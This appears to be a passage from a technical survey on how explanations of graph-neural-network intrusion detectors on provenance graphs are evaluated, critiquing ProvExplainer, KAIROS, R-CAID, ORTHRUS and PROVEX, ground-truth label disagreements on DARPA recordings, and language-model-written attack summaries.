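When researchers know how an attack unfolded, they often judge explanations by comparing them with the record of that attack. The argument runs:

1. The explanation of an alert names nodes from the documented attack.
2. Therefore the detector recognised the attack, and the explainer correctly reported what the detector used.

The conclusion contains two claims, and either can be false when the first statement is true. The detector may have relied on something other than the attack, and the explainer may have reported something other than what the detector relied on. This gives four cases:

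| | Faithful explainer | Unfaithful explainer |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector relied on the attack** | Match, unless the record omits the events it used | Match or mismatch |
| **Detector relied on something else** | Mismatch, unless the clue belongs to a documented node | Match or mismatch |

Both a match and a mismatch can occur in each of the four cases. In the Firefox attack, the detector might have raised an alert only because the process name *clean* was new to it. A faithful explanation would then name *clean* and match the record of the attack, but the detector would have reacted the same way to a harmless new program. If the detector instead responded to a failed exploit that the record leaves out, a faithful explanation would not match the record, even though the detector recognised the attack.

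A match is stronger evidence for the first case when the other three cases produce matches less often. Suppose all four cases start out equally likely, and a match has a probability of 90% in the first case and 30% in each of the others. A match then raises the probability of the first case from 25% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 50%. But if the explainer tends to pick nodes that look like an attack regardless of what the detector used, a match might also have a probability of 90% in the two cases where the explanation is unfaithful. A match would then raise the probability of the first case only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.9) = 30%.

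### ProvExplainer

The most detailed attempt to check explanations against documented attacks comes from Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting GNN-based IDS Detections Using Provenance Graph Structural Features*. Their system, ProvExplainer, explains GNNs that classify whole provenance graphs as benign or malicious. It trains a decision tree, which reaches a label through a series of simple tests, to imitate the GNN:

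1. A mining program lists small subgraphs that occur in the attack graphs of the training data, and ProvExplainer keeps those that best separate attack graphs from benign ones.
2. ProvExplainer computes six statistics for each graph, such as how central its nodes are and how many triangles they form.
3. It trains the tree to predict the GNN's label from the patterns and statistics, giving more weight to graphs that the tree gets wrong.
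4. To explain an alert, it follows the tree's path to the label and lists the nodes that take part in the patterns on that path. Patterns nearer the top of the tree rank higher.

The first step scores each pattern separately on the attack graphs and the benign graphs:

$$\text{score} = 0.2\,\text{diversity} + 0.4\,\text{coverage} + 0.1\,\text{size} + 0.3\,\text{support}$$

Diversity reflects the variety of node and edge types in the pattern, coverage is the share of graphs that contain it, and support is how often it occurs within a graph. ProvExplainer keeps the patterns with the largest difference between the two scores. For a pattern found in 80% of attack graphs and 10% of benign ones, coverage adds 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to that difference. Diversity has no effect on the choice because it depends only on the pattern, so it is the same in both scores and cancels out.

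In one case study, a phishing attack causes Firefox to download a Trojan to */tmp/vUgefal*. The Trojan then creates many copies of itself under the name *firefox*. In one of the patterns ProvExplainer found, a process writes the file and several others read it. The tree also used the clustering coefficient, which measures how densely a node's neighbours connect to one another. This coefficient rises as the copies read the same files.

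ProvExplainer cannot identify any nodes when the tree's path contains only statistics, and its explanations are valid only when the tree and the GNN give the same label. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore measure agreement between the two sets of labels with a weighted F1 score, and report 95% overall. For GAT and GraphSAGE, the two kinds of GNN they tested, average agreement was 93% and 89% on DARPA recordings, 95% for both on simulated attacks from an earlier study, and 98% and 97% on malware that impersonates ordinary Windows programs.

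The DARPA data contained only 30 attack graphs alongside 5,695 benign ones, so the agreement figures cover few of the alerts an analyst would want explained.

### Why agreement on labels does not establish shared reasons

Suppose one GNN responds to triangles and another responds to the number of files in the graph, but the two agree on the label of every graph in the data. ProvExplainer uses no information about a GNN except its labels, so it would train the same tree for both, apart from random variation, and explain their alerts in the same way. That explanation would be wrong for at least one of them.

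Requiring high agreement rules out some trees, since a tree that often gives different labels from the GNN cannot describe it well. Choosing between the remaining trees requires graphs that they label differently, such as a graph with many triangles but few files.

The tree's features also limit the explanations it can give. ProvExplainer ignores text and numerical attributes, such as file names and the amount of data transferred, partly because intruders can change names more easily than the structure of an attack. If a detector responded to an unfamiliar name, ProvExplainer could only give a structural reason that happened to coincide with it. Mukherjee and colleagues leave explanations of individual nodes and edges to future work, so their results do not extend to detectors such as KAIROS and Velox, which score events.

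### Comparing ProvExplainer with other explainers

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ProvExplainer with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX. Only one of their three tests, Fidelity+, reruns the GNN. It removes the $k$ most important nodes and checks whether the label changes. ProvExplainer did up to 29% better than the other explainers on Fidelity+.

Their version of Fidelity− is less informative than the usual one. It removes $k$ randomly chosen nodes that the explainer marks as unimportant, whereas the usual version removes everything outside the explanation. The DARPA attack graphs have 777 nodes on average, so removing ten would leave almost all the evidence in place, whichever nodes the explanation included. ProvExplainer's advantage on this measure was up to 12%.

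The second test compares explanations with documented entities, which are the processes, files and network connections named in malware databases, technical reports and the datasets' own documentation. If $V_k$ is the set of $k$ nodes in the explanation and $D$ is the set of documented entities, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|V_k \cap D|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|V_k \cap D|}{|D|}$$

ProvExplainer improved precision by up to 27% and recall by up to 25%. It performed best on the simulated multi-step attacks, but came second on the malware samples when explaining GAT. Some of these samples contained patterns missing from its training data.

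The third test measures the distance in the graph from the nodes in the explanation to the documented ones, averaged over the documented nodes. A short distance should mean less searching for an analyst:

| Data | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SubgraphX | ProvExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA attacks | 3.29 | 2.60 | 2.36 | 2.18 |
| Attacks from an earlier study | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.85 | 1.24 |
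| Malware posing as ordinary programs | 2.04 | 1.74 | 1.77 | 1.34 |

Mukherjee and colleagues call this measure human actionability, but they calculated it from the graph and did not time analysts at work. It also favours hubs. In the four-node graph, A is at most one step from every node, so naming A would always give a short distance. On the DARPA attacks, ProvExplainer's lead over SubgraphX was less than a fifth of a step.

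The second and third tests measure plausibility, because neither checks what the GNN used. ProvExplainer also has an advantage in these tests that is unrelated to the GNN. It uses the true labels to select patterns that are more common in attack graphs than in benign ones, and Mukherjee and colleagues tuned its settings partly on precision and recall. They kept the final test graphs separate, so the results fairly measure how well ProvExplainer finds documented attack nodes. But an explainer built this way would tend to find those nodes even if the GNN had relied on something else, the situation in which a match raised the probability only to 30%.

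A mismatch between an explanation and the known attack is equally ambiguous. In the phishing case, PGExplainer highlighted *xfce4-appfinder*, a harmless program that a DARPA script had started to simulate office work. Mukherjee and colleagues count this as an error by PGExplainer. It may be, but the GNN may also have learned to associate the script with attack recordings, in which case PGExplainer exposed a fault in the detector. Removing the program from the graph and running the GNN again would help distinguish these two possibilities.

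### Two sets of labels for the same attack

So far, we have assumed that the record of the attack is correct. For the DARPA recordings, researchers have compiled lists of malicious nodes from written reports of the exercises, and these lists differ greatly.

*MAGIC* (2023) describes a detector that learns to rebuild hidden parts of benign graphs and flags nodes whose vectors are unlike those from training. It reports 94.4% precision on CADETS, using labels from the earlier detector ThreaTrace, which mark 12,846 of the test nodes as malicious. In September 2026, Moon and colleagues compared the same output with the labels released with ORTHRUS, which mark only 46 of the test nodes as malicious. Of the 13,575 nodes MAGIC flagged, 8 were among those 46, so precision fell to 0.06%.

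Most of this fall comes from the ORTHRUS list being much shorter. The ThreaTrace labels cover 3.6% of the nodes and the ORTHRUS labels 0.013%, a 280-fold difference. Dividing MAGIC's precision by these shares shows that it did 26 times better than random guessing with the ThreaTrace labels and 4.6 times better with the ORTHRUS labels.

The effect on explanations would be just as large. If an explainer chose ten of MAGIC's flagged nodes at random for each explanation, about nine of the ten would match the documented attack under the ThreaTrace labels. Under the ORTHRUS labels, about one explanation in 170 would contain any matching node.

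MAGIC's released code also uses the ThreaTrace labels before the final evaluation. It removes events involving labelled nodes from the training data and sets the alert threshold using the test labels. Agreement between MAGIC's output and these labels is therefore not fully independent evidence.

Moon and colleagues do not claim that the shorter list is right. The ThreaTrace list has no timestamps or reasons for including each node, so they could not tell whether it contains malicious nodes, their surroundings or both. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the ORTHRUS list with DARPA's reports and another dataset and found that it missed several documented attacks, including a phishing email with an executable attachment. After checking times, names, file paths and causal links in the logs, they added 21 nodes across three recordings. An explanation naming one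 of those nodes would have counted as wrong until the list was corrected.

They made these additions before training any models, so their own detector could not influence the labels. However, they also support the new labels by noting that several detectors flagged many of the added nodes. This is weak evidence, because detectors can flag harmless nodes for being unfamiliar. The reasoning also becomes circular if the labels are then used to validate those detectors.

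### Neighbourhood credit

ThreaTrace's results depend even more on how one counts a match. *threaTrace* (2021) describes a group of GNNs that predict a node's type, such as process or file, from how many events of each kind enter and leave it. The detector flags a node if none of the GNNs confidently predicts its correct type. Once it has flagged more than two nodes, it raises an alert and searches up to two steps around them.

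The evaluation uses the same distance. Under neighbourhood credit, a missed malicious node counts as detected if it lies within two steps of a detected one, and a false alarm within two steps of any malicious node does not count.

For example, suppose that B and D are malicious in the four-node graph and a detector flags B and C. With exact matching, one of the two flagged nodes is correct, so precision is 0.5. With neighbourhood credit, D counts as detected because it is two steps from B, and C no longer counts as a false alarm for the same reason. Precision and recall are then both 1, although the detector flagged a harmless node and missed a malicious one.

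Moon and colleagues applied both rules and both sets of labels to the 994 alarms that ThreaTrace raised on CADETS:

| Labels | Exact matching | Neighbourhood credit |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 7 of 994 (0.007) | 12,847 of 13,690 (0.938) |
| ORTHRUS | 9 of 994 (0.009) | 26 of 704 (0.037) |

Only seven alarms were on nodes in ThreaTrace's list. Neighbourhood credit added 12,840 nodes that the detector had not flagged and dropped 144 false alarms, which produced a precision of 0.938.

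With exact matching, the choice of labels also determines whether ThreaTrace does better or worse than chance. It found seven of the nodes on its own list, whereas picking 994 nodes at random would have found about 36. By the ORTHRUS labels, it found nine nodes, about 70 times the average of 0.13 expected from random choice.

Neighbourhood credit is reasonable because an analyst who investigates an alarm will look at nearby nodes and may find the attack there. But many nodes in these graphs are close to an attack. For a corrected version of Velox, Moon and colleagues found that 79% of false alarms on CADETS had a malicious node within two steps, compared with 82% of harmless nodes of the same type with a similar number of connections. On THEIA, another recording from the exercises, the figures were 85% for false alarms and 71% for the comparison nodes.

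The rule cannot support a claim about which node drove a score. If a two-layer GNN flags a malicious node, every node that can influence that node's vector is close enough that the rule would not count it as a false alarm, so an explanation could name any of them without penalty.

Message passing makes the problem worse. Yang and colleagues observed in preliminary experiments that an unfamiliar attribute on one node can make its ordinary neighbours look abnormal. If the unfamiliar node belonged to the attack, neighbourhood credit would not count an alarm on such a neighbour as an error, so the evaluation would hide that the detector had flagged the wrong node.

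### Labels that cover a whole process

Even exact matching has a problem, because the process labels that Guerra and colleagues examined in August 2026 cover a hijacked program's ordinary work as well as the intruder's actions. The labels also don't record when a process became malicious, so Guerra and colleagues kept in the training data any process that was active before the test period, even if it later took part in an attack.

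When an explanation is made of events, a match with a documented attack process can be almost meaningless. Suppose the documented process is a hijacked mail program with 1,000 events in the log, ten of which scan the network for the intruder. An event picked at random from that program would always match the documented process, but it would be malicious only 1% of the time.

These labels can also miss failed exploits, which leads to the opposite error. If a detector responded to a failed exploit, its alert would look like a false alarm, and a faithful explanation would seem to name the wrong node.

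Labels on events would reduce both problems. Three of the four recordings in the study's main comparison have such labels, but Trace does not. Using them would also require a way to translate each detector's output into events. Guerra and colleagues recommend that future labels show where the causal evidence is ambiguous, since the written reports do not always establish which actions belonged to the attack.

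### An input that the description left out

An explanation can also match the attack but be wrong because the detector does not work as described. For example, Moon and colleagues traced the leak of edge counts into Velox to a step that prepares the features for each batch of events.

The code first stores the average of a node's features from the events in which it is the source. It then adds the features from each event in which the node is the destination, without clearing the stored value, and divides by the number of those events, $d$. If the node's features are $x$, the result is

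$$\tilde x = \frac{x + d\,x}{d} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)x$$

A feature of 1 therefore becomes 2 if the node receives one event in the batch, 1.5 if it receives two and 1.1 if it receives ten. A correct average would always give 1. The fault affects only nodes that appear in both roles in the same batch.

The effect is clearest in a version of Velox whose only declared node attribute is node type. With three node types and ten event types, there are 3 × 3 × 10 = 90 possible combinations, so the detector should produce at most 90 different scores. Moon and colleagues found that each trained model produced more than 2,100 on CADETS.

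They then trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they had the fault, and measured attack detection precision (ADP), which summarises the share of attacks a detector finds at different levels of precision. Correcting the code lowered average ADP from 0.220 to 0.0013 on CADETS and from 0.647 to 0.0005 on THEIA, so nearly all of this version's ability to find attacks had come from the unintended input.

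The effect varied more when Velox also used names and addresses. In one common configuration, the correction lowered ADP by 0.376 on CADETS but made no clear difference on THEIA. An explanation that was roughly right for one machine could therefore have missed a major influence on another.

Suppose the faulty detector flags an attack process, and an explainer attributes the score to the process's type. The node is correct and the attribute is one of the declared inputs, but the score may have depended on how many events fell in the same batch. An explainer that deletes events and reruns the whole program could reveal this, because going from two incoming events to one changes the feature from 1.5 to 2. An explainer that starts from the prepared features could not attribute the score to the event count, because the count is not a separate input at that stage.

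### Planted patterns and injected anomalies

Synthetic data avoids unreliable labels because researchers plant the pattern that counts as the correct answer, but it does not show what the detector used. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) and Rathee and colleagues both warn that a network may not rely on the planted pattern.

The planted pattern may also be larger than the network needs to predict the label. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examines a pattern from the early tests of explainers, a five-node house made of a square with a triangle on top. The square or the triangle alone predicts the label nearly as well as the whole house. A network could therefore rely on the triangle, and an explainer that correctly returned it would find only three of the house's six edges. The paper recommends finding the most compact pattern that supports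 the trained network's prediction and using it as the correct answer.

Some evidence supports judging explanations by whether they match planted answers. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* tested explainers on three datasets with known patterns and found that explainers with better necessity and sufficiency scores also tended to match the patterns better. We would expect this if the networks had learned the patterns. The result does not show that the two kinds of test would agree for a network that relied on something else, which is when the choice between them matters.

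It is better to test first whether the planted pattern matters to the network, as Amara and colleagues did by comparing the effect of removing the true pattern with that of removing random edges. If removing the pattern changes the network's output no more than removing random edges does, there is little reason to judge explanations by how well they match the pattern.

Researchers can check explanations of injected anomalies more directly, by scoring the same graph with and without the injection. Suppose they raised B's value in the four-node graph from 1 to 10. A's score would rise from 1 to 4. Nothing else changed, so B caused the entire rise, and a correct explanation of the rise has to name B. This comparison does not depend on attack labels, but it explains only the rise, not the whole score, to which D also contributes.

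In a system log, an injection usually changes several things at once, such as the number of events, their order and the names involved. The comparison shows that the injection raised the score, but not which of these changes mattered. To find out, researchers would have to vary them separately.

Injected events can also create misleading matches. Moon and colleagues added activity to processes descended from an attack and found that the added activity could trigger alerts by itself when it involved a process already labelled as malicious. Such an alert would match the documented attack even if the detector had missed everything the intruder originally did.

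## Tracing multi-step attacks from flagged nodes

When a detector flags a few nodes, the analyst still needs to reconstruct the attack path, the chain of causally linked events from the intruder's entry to the final effect. In the Firefox attack, for example, the analyst should be able to trace an alert on the hijacked mail program back to the browser and forward to the machines that the program scanned.

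Analysts reconstruct this path by tracing dependencies in the log of the computer's activity. This is a different task from explaining the score, because the log doesn't record how the detector computed it.

### Backward and forward tracing

A file depends on any process that wrote to it, and a process depends on any file it read. Tracing follows the flow of information, which can run against the direction of an edge, as when *clean* receives data from a socket.

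Backward tracing from an event works as follows:

1. Find the node that the information came from, and note the time of the event.
2. Collect every earlier event that carried information into that node.
3. Repeat both steps for each collected event, using its own time as the new limit.

Forward tracing collects later events that carried information onwards. Both methods look for paths of events $e_1, \dots, e_k$ such that

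$$\text{dst}(e_i) = \text{src}(e_{i+1}), \qquad t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_k$$

where src and dst are the nodes that the information leaves and enters, and $t_i$ is the time of event $e_i$.

Suppose an analyst starts from the event in which *clean* wrote the file *profile*. Information entered *clean* through two earlier events, when it received data from the intruder's server and when its program file was executed. Firefox wrote that program file, so the trace continues to every web page and file that Firefox had read before writing it. One of those pages carried the exploit, but the log shows only that the browser received data and later wrote a file, so the trace has to keep all the pages and files.

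The number of reachable events therefore explodes. If every node has ten earlier sources, five steps back can lead to 100,000 nodes, and a browser or web server that runs for days has far more than ten. Jiang and colleagues compared the number of nodes that descend from an attack's source with the number they identified as malicious by hand. E3 and E5 are two of DARPA's exercises:

| Recording | All descendants | Malicious by hand | Ratio |
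|---|---|---|---|
| E3-CADETS | 2,062 | 68 | 30 |
| E3-THEIA | 35,794 | 118 | 303 |
| E3-ClearScope | 2,750 | 41 | 67 |
| E5-CADETS | 401,065 | 123 | 3,261 |
| E5-THEIA | 9,374 | 69 | 136 |
| E5-ClearScope | 1,020 | 51 | 20 |

On E5-CADETS, the descendants make up 13% of all the nodes in the test data.

Practical tools therefore rank or prune the paths. *TPPR* (2025), for example, starts from abnormal nodes, labels activity with known attack techniques and prioritizes paths whose techniques follow a typical order. It reports cutting a graph from 700,000 edges to 20 while keeping 91% of the critical attack nodes. These paths help an investigation because they resemble earlier attacks, but that resemblance doesn't show what the detector responded to.

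### Why a correct path does not explain an alert

If a detector flags *clean* only because its name is new, backward tracing from *clean* still leads to Firefox and the intruder's server. This path is correct, but the detector did not use it to flag *clean*.

Tracing from a false alarm also produces a path, since every process has ancestors. A monthly maintenance script, for example, has a parent process, input files and perhaps a network connection. These can look like an intrusion when displayed as a chain of events leading to an alert.

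A faithful attribution can leave out real steps of an attack if the detector scored them as normal. KAIROS's summary of the Firefox attack lacks the browser's connections to two malicious addresses. Cheng and colleagues explain that these events had low errors because browsers often exchange data with outside addresses.

Other steps may lie outside the receptive field. In the same attack, Firefox wrote the file *clean*, which ran as a process and wrote the file *profile*. That file also ran as a process and injected code into the mail program. Firefox is five steps from the mail program along this chain. If a two-layer network without memory flagged the mail program, a faithful explanation could not include Firefox, even though the attack began there.

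An analyst can connect the two tasks by removing a step of the traced path and rescoring the graph. If the score falls, the step may have helped cause the alert, though the problems with removal tests described earlier still apply. A step may still belong to the attack even if removing it doesn't change the score.

### KAIROS: linking windows through suspicious nodes

KAIROS reconstructs attacks mainly from its own errors. It groups time windows into queues, adding a new window to any queue with which it shares a suspicious node, meaning a rare node with a high-error event, and otherwise starting a new queue. It then multiplies the scores of the windows in each queue. After an alert, KAIROS merges repeated events in the flagged queue, sorts the high-error events into communities, and presents each community to the analyst as a candidate summary graph.

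By linking windows, KAIROS can follow an intruder who pauses between steps. An unusual but harmless event is less likely to share a suspicious node with other windows, so its score has less chance to grow.

The full E3-CADETS recording has 10.1 million events, 1,248 of which Cheng and colleagues label as part of the attack. KAIROS flagged all four windows that contained attack activity and one that did not. It reduced the 115,712 events in the flagged queue to a summary graph with 26 edges and 18 nodes. An analyst can read a graph of that size in minutes, but must also rule out a few harmless candidates that KAIROS produces. One of them shows the download tool *wget*, which the analyst would check by finding out which addresses it contacted or asking the user about the files.

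KAIROS selects events for its summary graph by their high errors, so the graph omits necessary attack steps with low errors, which can leave gaps in the chain. The graph does not trace the attack path or explain the alert.

Dividing the graph into communities can also cause gaps. KAIROS uses the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between communities to increase modularity, a measure of how much more densely nodes connect within communities than between them. If two triangles of equally anomalous events are joined by one more such event, modularity is 0.36 when each triangle forms its own community and 0 when all six nodes form one. Two busy stages of an attack linked by a single event could therefore appear in separate summary graphs.

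KAIROS's memory also makes it harder to tell an attack from its aftermath. In E5-CADETS, the intruder got in through the web server Nginx and then no longer needed it, but KAIROS kept flagging windows in which Nginx served ordinary requests. Cheng and colleagues argue that a compromised server remains a problem, and they count these nine windows as correct in an adjusted result, which raises precision from 0.438 to 1. They attribute the continued flagging to Nginx's stored history. One could test this by deleting the attack from that history and scoring the later requests again.

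### R-CAID: attaching root causes before training

In *R-CAID*, Goyal, Wang and Bates change the graph so that the detector can use a distant entry point. They describe an attack in which an intruder takes over Firefox, gains administrator rights and injects code into *sshd*, the server for remote logins. An *sshd* process that descends from Firefox is a strong sign of an intrusion, but a network that combines only nearby nodes may never connect the two. Goyal and colleagues call this limitation the curse of locality.

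Adding layers until the network reaches every ancestor would be expensive and hard to train. R-CAID shortens the distance instead:

1. Treat a file or socket as a root cause if information flows out of it in its first recorded event.
2. Copy the features of each root cause to an extra node.
3. Add an edge from the extra node to everything that descends from the root cause.
4. Train the network on benign activity to place processes that run the same program close together.
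5. Score a new process by its distance from the nearest cluster of training processes.

The extra nodes send information to other nodes but receive none, so they keep their original features. An intruder can make a process behave like its harmless neighbours but cannot change how the break-in happened.

Common root causes, such as a system library that every program loads, would add a huge number of edges but little information. R-CAID can therefore drop any root that connects to more than a set share of the graph. On ten simulated attacks, dropping roots connected to more than 5% of the graph cut memory use by 97.6% and AUC by 2.53%.

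Adding root-cause nodes improved detection. On THEIA, R-CAID had an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.897 for a similar network without those nodes. On Trace, the AUCs were 0.990 and 0.645.

However, part of R-CAID's lead could come from how Goyal and colleagues labelled the nodes. They traced forward from each attack's entry points and labelled every node they reached as malicious, which they acknowledge covers more than the true attack. A node's label therefore depends on its ancestors, and the extra edges give R-CAID information about those ancestors.

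They also tested an attacker who knows the model and all the data and can add edges to the graph. On THEIA, R-CAID's AUC fell to 0.941 and the plain network's to 0.820. On Trace, R-CAID's AUC fell much further, from 0.990 to 0.660, while the plain network's fell from 0.645 to 0.541. R-CAID still scored higher on both datasets, but its lead on Trace shrank from 0.345 to 0.119.

Linking an alert to a root cause gives investigators a possible entry point but not the steps in between. The link does not show that the root cause produced the alert, because a process has many roots and a neighbourhood of its own. Deleting one root's edge and rescoring the process would test whether it did. Tracing forward from the root is still a large task, because the average attack root in THEIA connects to 4,156 nodes.

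### ORTHRUS and quality of attribution

ORTHRUS separates detection from tracing. Its network flags nodes first, using the threshold and clustering described at the start of this report. A second stage then reconstructs the attack around each flagged node:

1. Trace dependencies to find possible entry and exit points.
2. Extract the part of the graph that lies between each of these points and the flagged node.
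3. Give each extracted graph a score for how critical it is, and report the highest-scoring one.

Bilot and Pasquier write that this stage uses both the graph's structure and the detector's scores. The report can therefore include a low-error node because it connects the flagged node to an entry point. Such nodes fill some of the gaps that a summary of high-error events would leave, but their inclusion is not evidence that they raised any score.

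On six DARPA recordings, ORTHRUS's detection stage alone found at least one node from every attack and raised fewer false alarms than five earlier detectors. The tracing stage added more attack nodes while keeping false alarms low. Jiang and colleagues count an attack as detected if ORTHRUS flags any node directly involved in it, so the alert could still miss most of a detected attack's nodes unless tracing finds them.

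Jiang and colleagues aim for a high "quality of attribution", which they define as the effort an analyst needs to investigate an alert, find the root causes, understand the consequences and dismiss false alarms. "Attribution" here means connecting an alert to the nodes of an attack, whereas in the rest of this report it means dividing a score among parts of the input.

Quality of attribution therefore doesn't measure faithfulness. Suppose two detectors flag the same ten nodes, one because of how the processes behaved and the other because of unfamiliar file names. An analyst would need the same effort to investigate either alert, but faithful explanations of the two would differ. This could realistically happen, since Velox matched ORTHRUS on these recordings using only names and addresses. Bilot and Pasquier were surprised that this was enough, and they question whether the recordings are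 realistic.

The measure captures how much an analyst still has to read, which faithfulness tests ignore. An explanation can reproduce a score perfectly and still leave thousands of events to read.

### PROVEX: three explainers on one attack

PROVEX adds explanations to KAIROS, so it combines a reconstructed attack with an account of the scores. Dhanuka and Rastogi tested it on a single attack on the CADETS host on 6 April 2018. For each window in the alert, PROVEX does the following:

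1. Select the 25 events with the largest errors.
2. Use a modified GraphMask to find a small set of edges that preserves each event's error, and combine the results for the window.
3. Add up the errors of the events at each node and select up to 20 nodes.
4. Run GNNExplainer and a new method, VA-TGExplainer, on the events involving those nodes.

PROVEX's modified version of GraphMask fits a separate mask to each event. In Schlichtkrull and colleagues' tests, most of GraphMask's advantage came from sharing one network across examples, so PROVEX may not have the same advantage.

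VA-TGExplainer learns a range of plausible masks instead of a single one. For the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, it learns a mean $\mu_{ij}$ and a variance $\sigma_{ij}^2$ and draws the weight

$$m_{ij} = \phi(\mu_{ij} + \epsilon_{ij}\,\sigma_{ij}), \qquad \epsilon_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

where $\phi$ is the sigmoid function. If either of two edges can account for an alert, both should receive moderate weights, whereas a single mask might pick one arbitrarily. Training minimises

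$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\text{CE}(f(G \odot m),\, y_{\text{true}})\right] + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\right) + \lambda_{\text{sp}}\,\Omega(\phi(\mu))$$

CE is the cross-entropy for the event's actual type, $D_{\text{KL}}$ keeps the distribution close to a standard normal one, and $\Omega$ penalises large masks.

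KAIROS also uses the cross-entropy for the actual type as its anomaly score, so minimising it favours edges that make the event look normal, as derived earlier. GNNExplainer is also set to use the actual type as its target. Of the three explainers, only the modified GraphMask has an objective that preserves the error.

The second term also pulls $\mu$ towards 0 for an edge that has no influence on the prediction, which moves the edge's weight towards $\phi(0) = 0.5$. Dhanuka and Rastogi interpret weights between 0.3 and 0.7 as moderate contributions, so such an edge could look moderately important unless the size penalty pushes its weight down. This might be one reason VA-TGExplainer sometimes gave moderate weights to many edges at once, which they report as hard to interpret. PROVEX does not include the variances in its final report, so an analyst cannot see which weights are uncertain.

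### What PROVEX's fidelity scores measure

Dhanuka and Rastogi report a necessity score of 0.82 and a sufficiency gap of 0.15 for GNNExplainer, but no such scores for the other two explainers and no random baseline. Without that baseline, the 0.82 is hard to judge, because removing random edges can also produce a substantial drop, as the tests on StrGNN showed.

It is also unclear what fell by 0.82. The paper defines the necessity score as a fall in "model probability". PROVEX's cut-off for a high error is 5.016, so KAIROS gave the actual type of any event above that cut-off a probability below $e^{-5.016}$, or about 0.7%, which is too low to fall by 0.82.

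Elsewhere, the paper describes the necessity score as the share of the anomaly score that disappears when the chosen edges are removed. A value of 0.82 is possible under that definition but would be surprising, because GNNExplainer selected edges that make the actual type more likely, and removing them should tend to raise the error. The probability of the type that KAIROS predicted could also fall by 0.82, but that would measure a loss of confidence in the prediction rather than a reduction in error.

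The sufficiency figure has a similar problem. In the methods section, a high value is good because it means the explanation alone reproduces the anomaly. The results table instead defines sufficiency as a gap, so a low value is good. The reported 0.15 is a good result only under the table's definition.

### Removing PROVEX's edges one at a time

A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Dhanuka and Rastogi removed five edges one at a time, reran KAIROS on the window and recorded the change in the anomaly score:

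| Removed edge | GraphMask weight | Change in anomaly score | Alert remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nginx* to *bash* | 0.85 | −78% | no |
| *bash* to */tmp/lib.so* | 0.79 | −52% | no |
| *bash* to 78.205.235.65:80 | 0.72 | −41% | no |
| *sshd* to a log | 0.12 | −3% | yes |
| *cron* to a temporary file | 0.08 | −1% | yes |

The weights and the effects rank the edges in the same order. Removing any one of the top three edges cleared the alert, so each was necessary for it under this test. These results support GraphMask's ranking but not the masks from GNNExplainer or VA-TGExplainer.

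The drops for the top three edges add up to 171%, so the effects overlap and are not shares of the score. For example, removing the edge from *nginx* to *bash* may change KAIROS's stored state for *bash*, and therefore the errors of later events.

Removing the two low-ranked edges shows that some removals have little effect, but two edges are too few to estimate how often removing a randomly chosen edge would clear the alert. The three top edges also involve *bash*, whereas the two low-ranked ones involve unrelated system processes. Removing other *nginx* or *bash* events would be a harder test of whether GraphMask found the right edges or only the right part of the graph.

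The paper also does not define the anomaly score in this table. KAIROS scores a window by the mean of its high errors. If the cut-off stays at 5.016, the mean must remain above 5.016 after the removal, so it can fall by 78% only if it started above 22.8. An error of 22.8 corresponds to a probability of about one in eight billion, so the average high-error event would have to be at least that improbable. The percentages probably refer to another quantity, such as a sum of errors or the score of a queue.

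PROVEX also explains only the 25 largest errors in each window, so it may leave out many events that raised the window's score. Of the 118,635 events in the five windows, 10,833 had errors above the cut-off. At least 88% of these high-error events were not part of the attack, since the whole recording contains only 1,248 attack events by Cheng and colleagues' labels.

### Checking PROVEX's story against other accounts

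Dhanuka and Rastogi label the top three edges as execution, persistence and exfiltration, which they consider consistent with the known attack. Other accounts support only parts of this interpretation.

According to Cheng and colleagues, the intruder exploited a vulnerable Nginx server, obtained a shell, downloaded a payload to */tmp/vUgefal* and ran it with root privileges. The payload then tried to reach two other machines and succeeded with one. The intruder also stored a payload at */var/log/devc* to inject into *sshd*, but the injection failed.

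DARPA's event log, which *TFLAG* (2025) reprints, records the exploit at 11:21 and a successful connection at 11:22. Later entries show attempts to reach the same two machines and a file transfer to */var/log/devc*. The log ends with a crash at about 12:08 that stopped the injection. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies 78.205.235.65 as one of the intruder's two command-and-control addresses.

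Together, these accounts support Nginx as the entry point, the use of a shell and a connection to a server that the intruder controlled. They describe that connection as command and control, not exfiltration. They do not mention */tmp/lib.so*, and the payload they place in */tmp* has a different name. FKIE-CAD's *DARPA TC3* explains that the exercises were meant to test technologies for recording provenance, so the reports may omit events that happened.

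More seriously, PROVEX's table of top edges covers the window from 11:00 to 11:15, which ended six minutes before the first entry in DARPA's log. Either the window is mislabeled or its edges come from something other than the documented attack. The removal results could be right in either case, since they concern what KAIROS computed.

Dhanuka and Rastogi report no user study. Their claim that PROVEX would help analysts is based on their own assessment and informal feedback from peers. They leave measuring stability and comparing with random edges to future work. Explaining an event took about one to five seconds, depending on the method.

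### Attack stories written by language models

A graph of 26 edges still takes some expertise to read, so newer systems use a language model to turn it into a report. *OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, 2025) combines a detector of anomalous subgraphs with language models that use audit logs to reconstruct how an attack unfolded.

After the detector computes a score and a selection method picks part of the graph, the language model describes that part in words. This adds another step at which the explanation can go wrong, because even if the selection is faithful, the text can include a reason that the detector never used.

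Suppose KAIROS flags an event because a web server rarely starts a shell, and the summary graph also shows the shell contacting an outside address. A language model might write that KAIROS raised the alert because the server was communicating with an intruder. This gives the wrong reason for the alert, even though both events are in the log and the server may have been communicating with an intruder.

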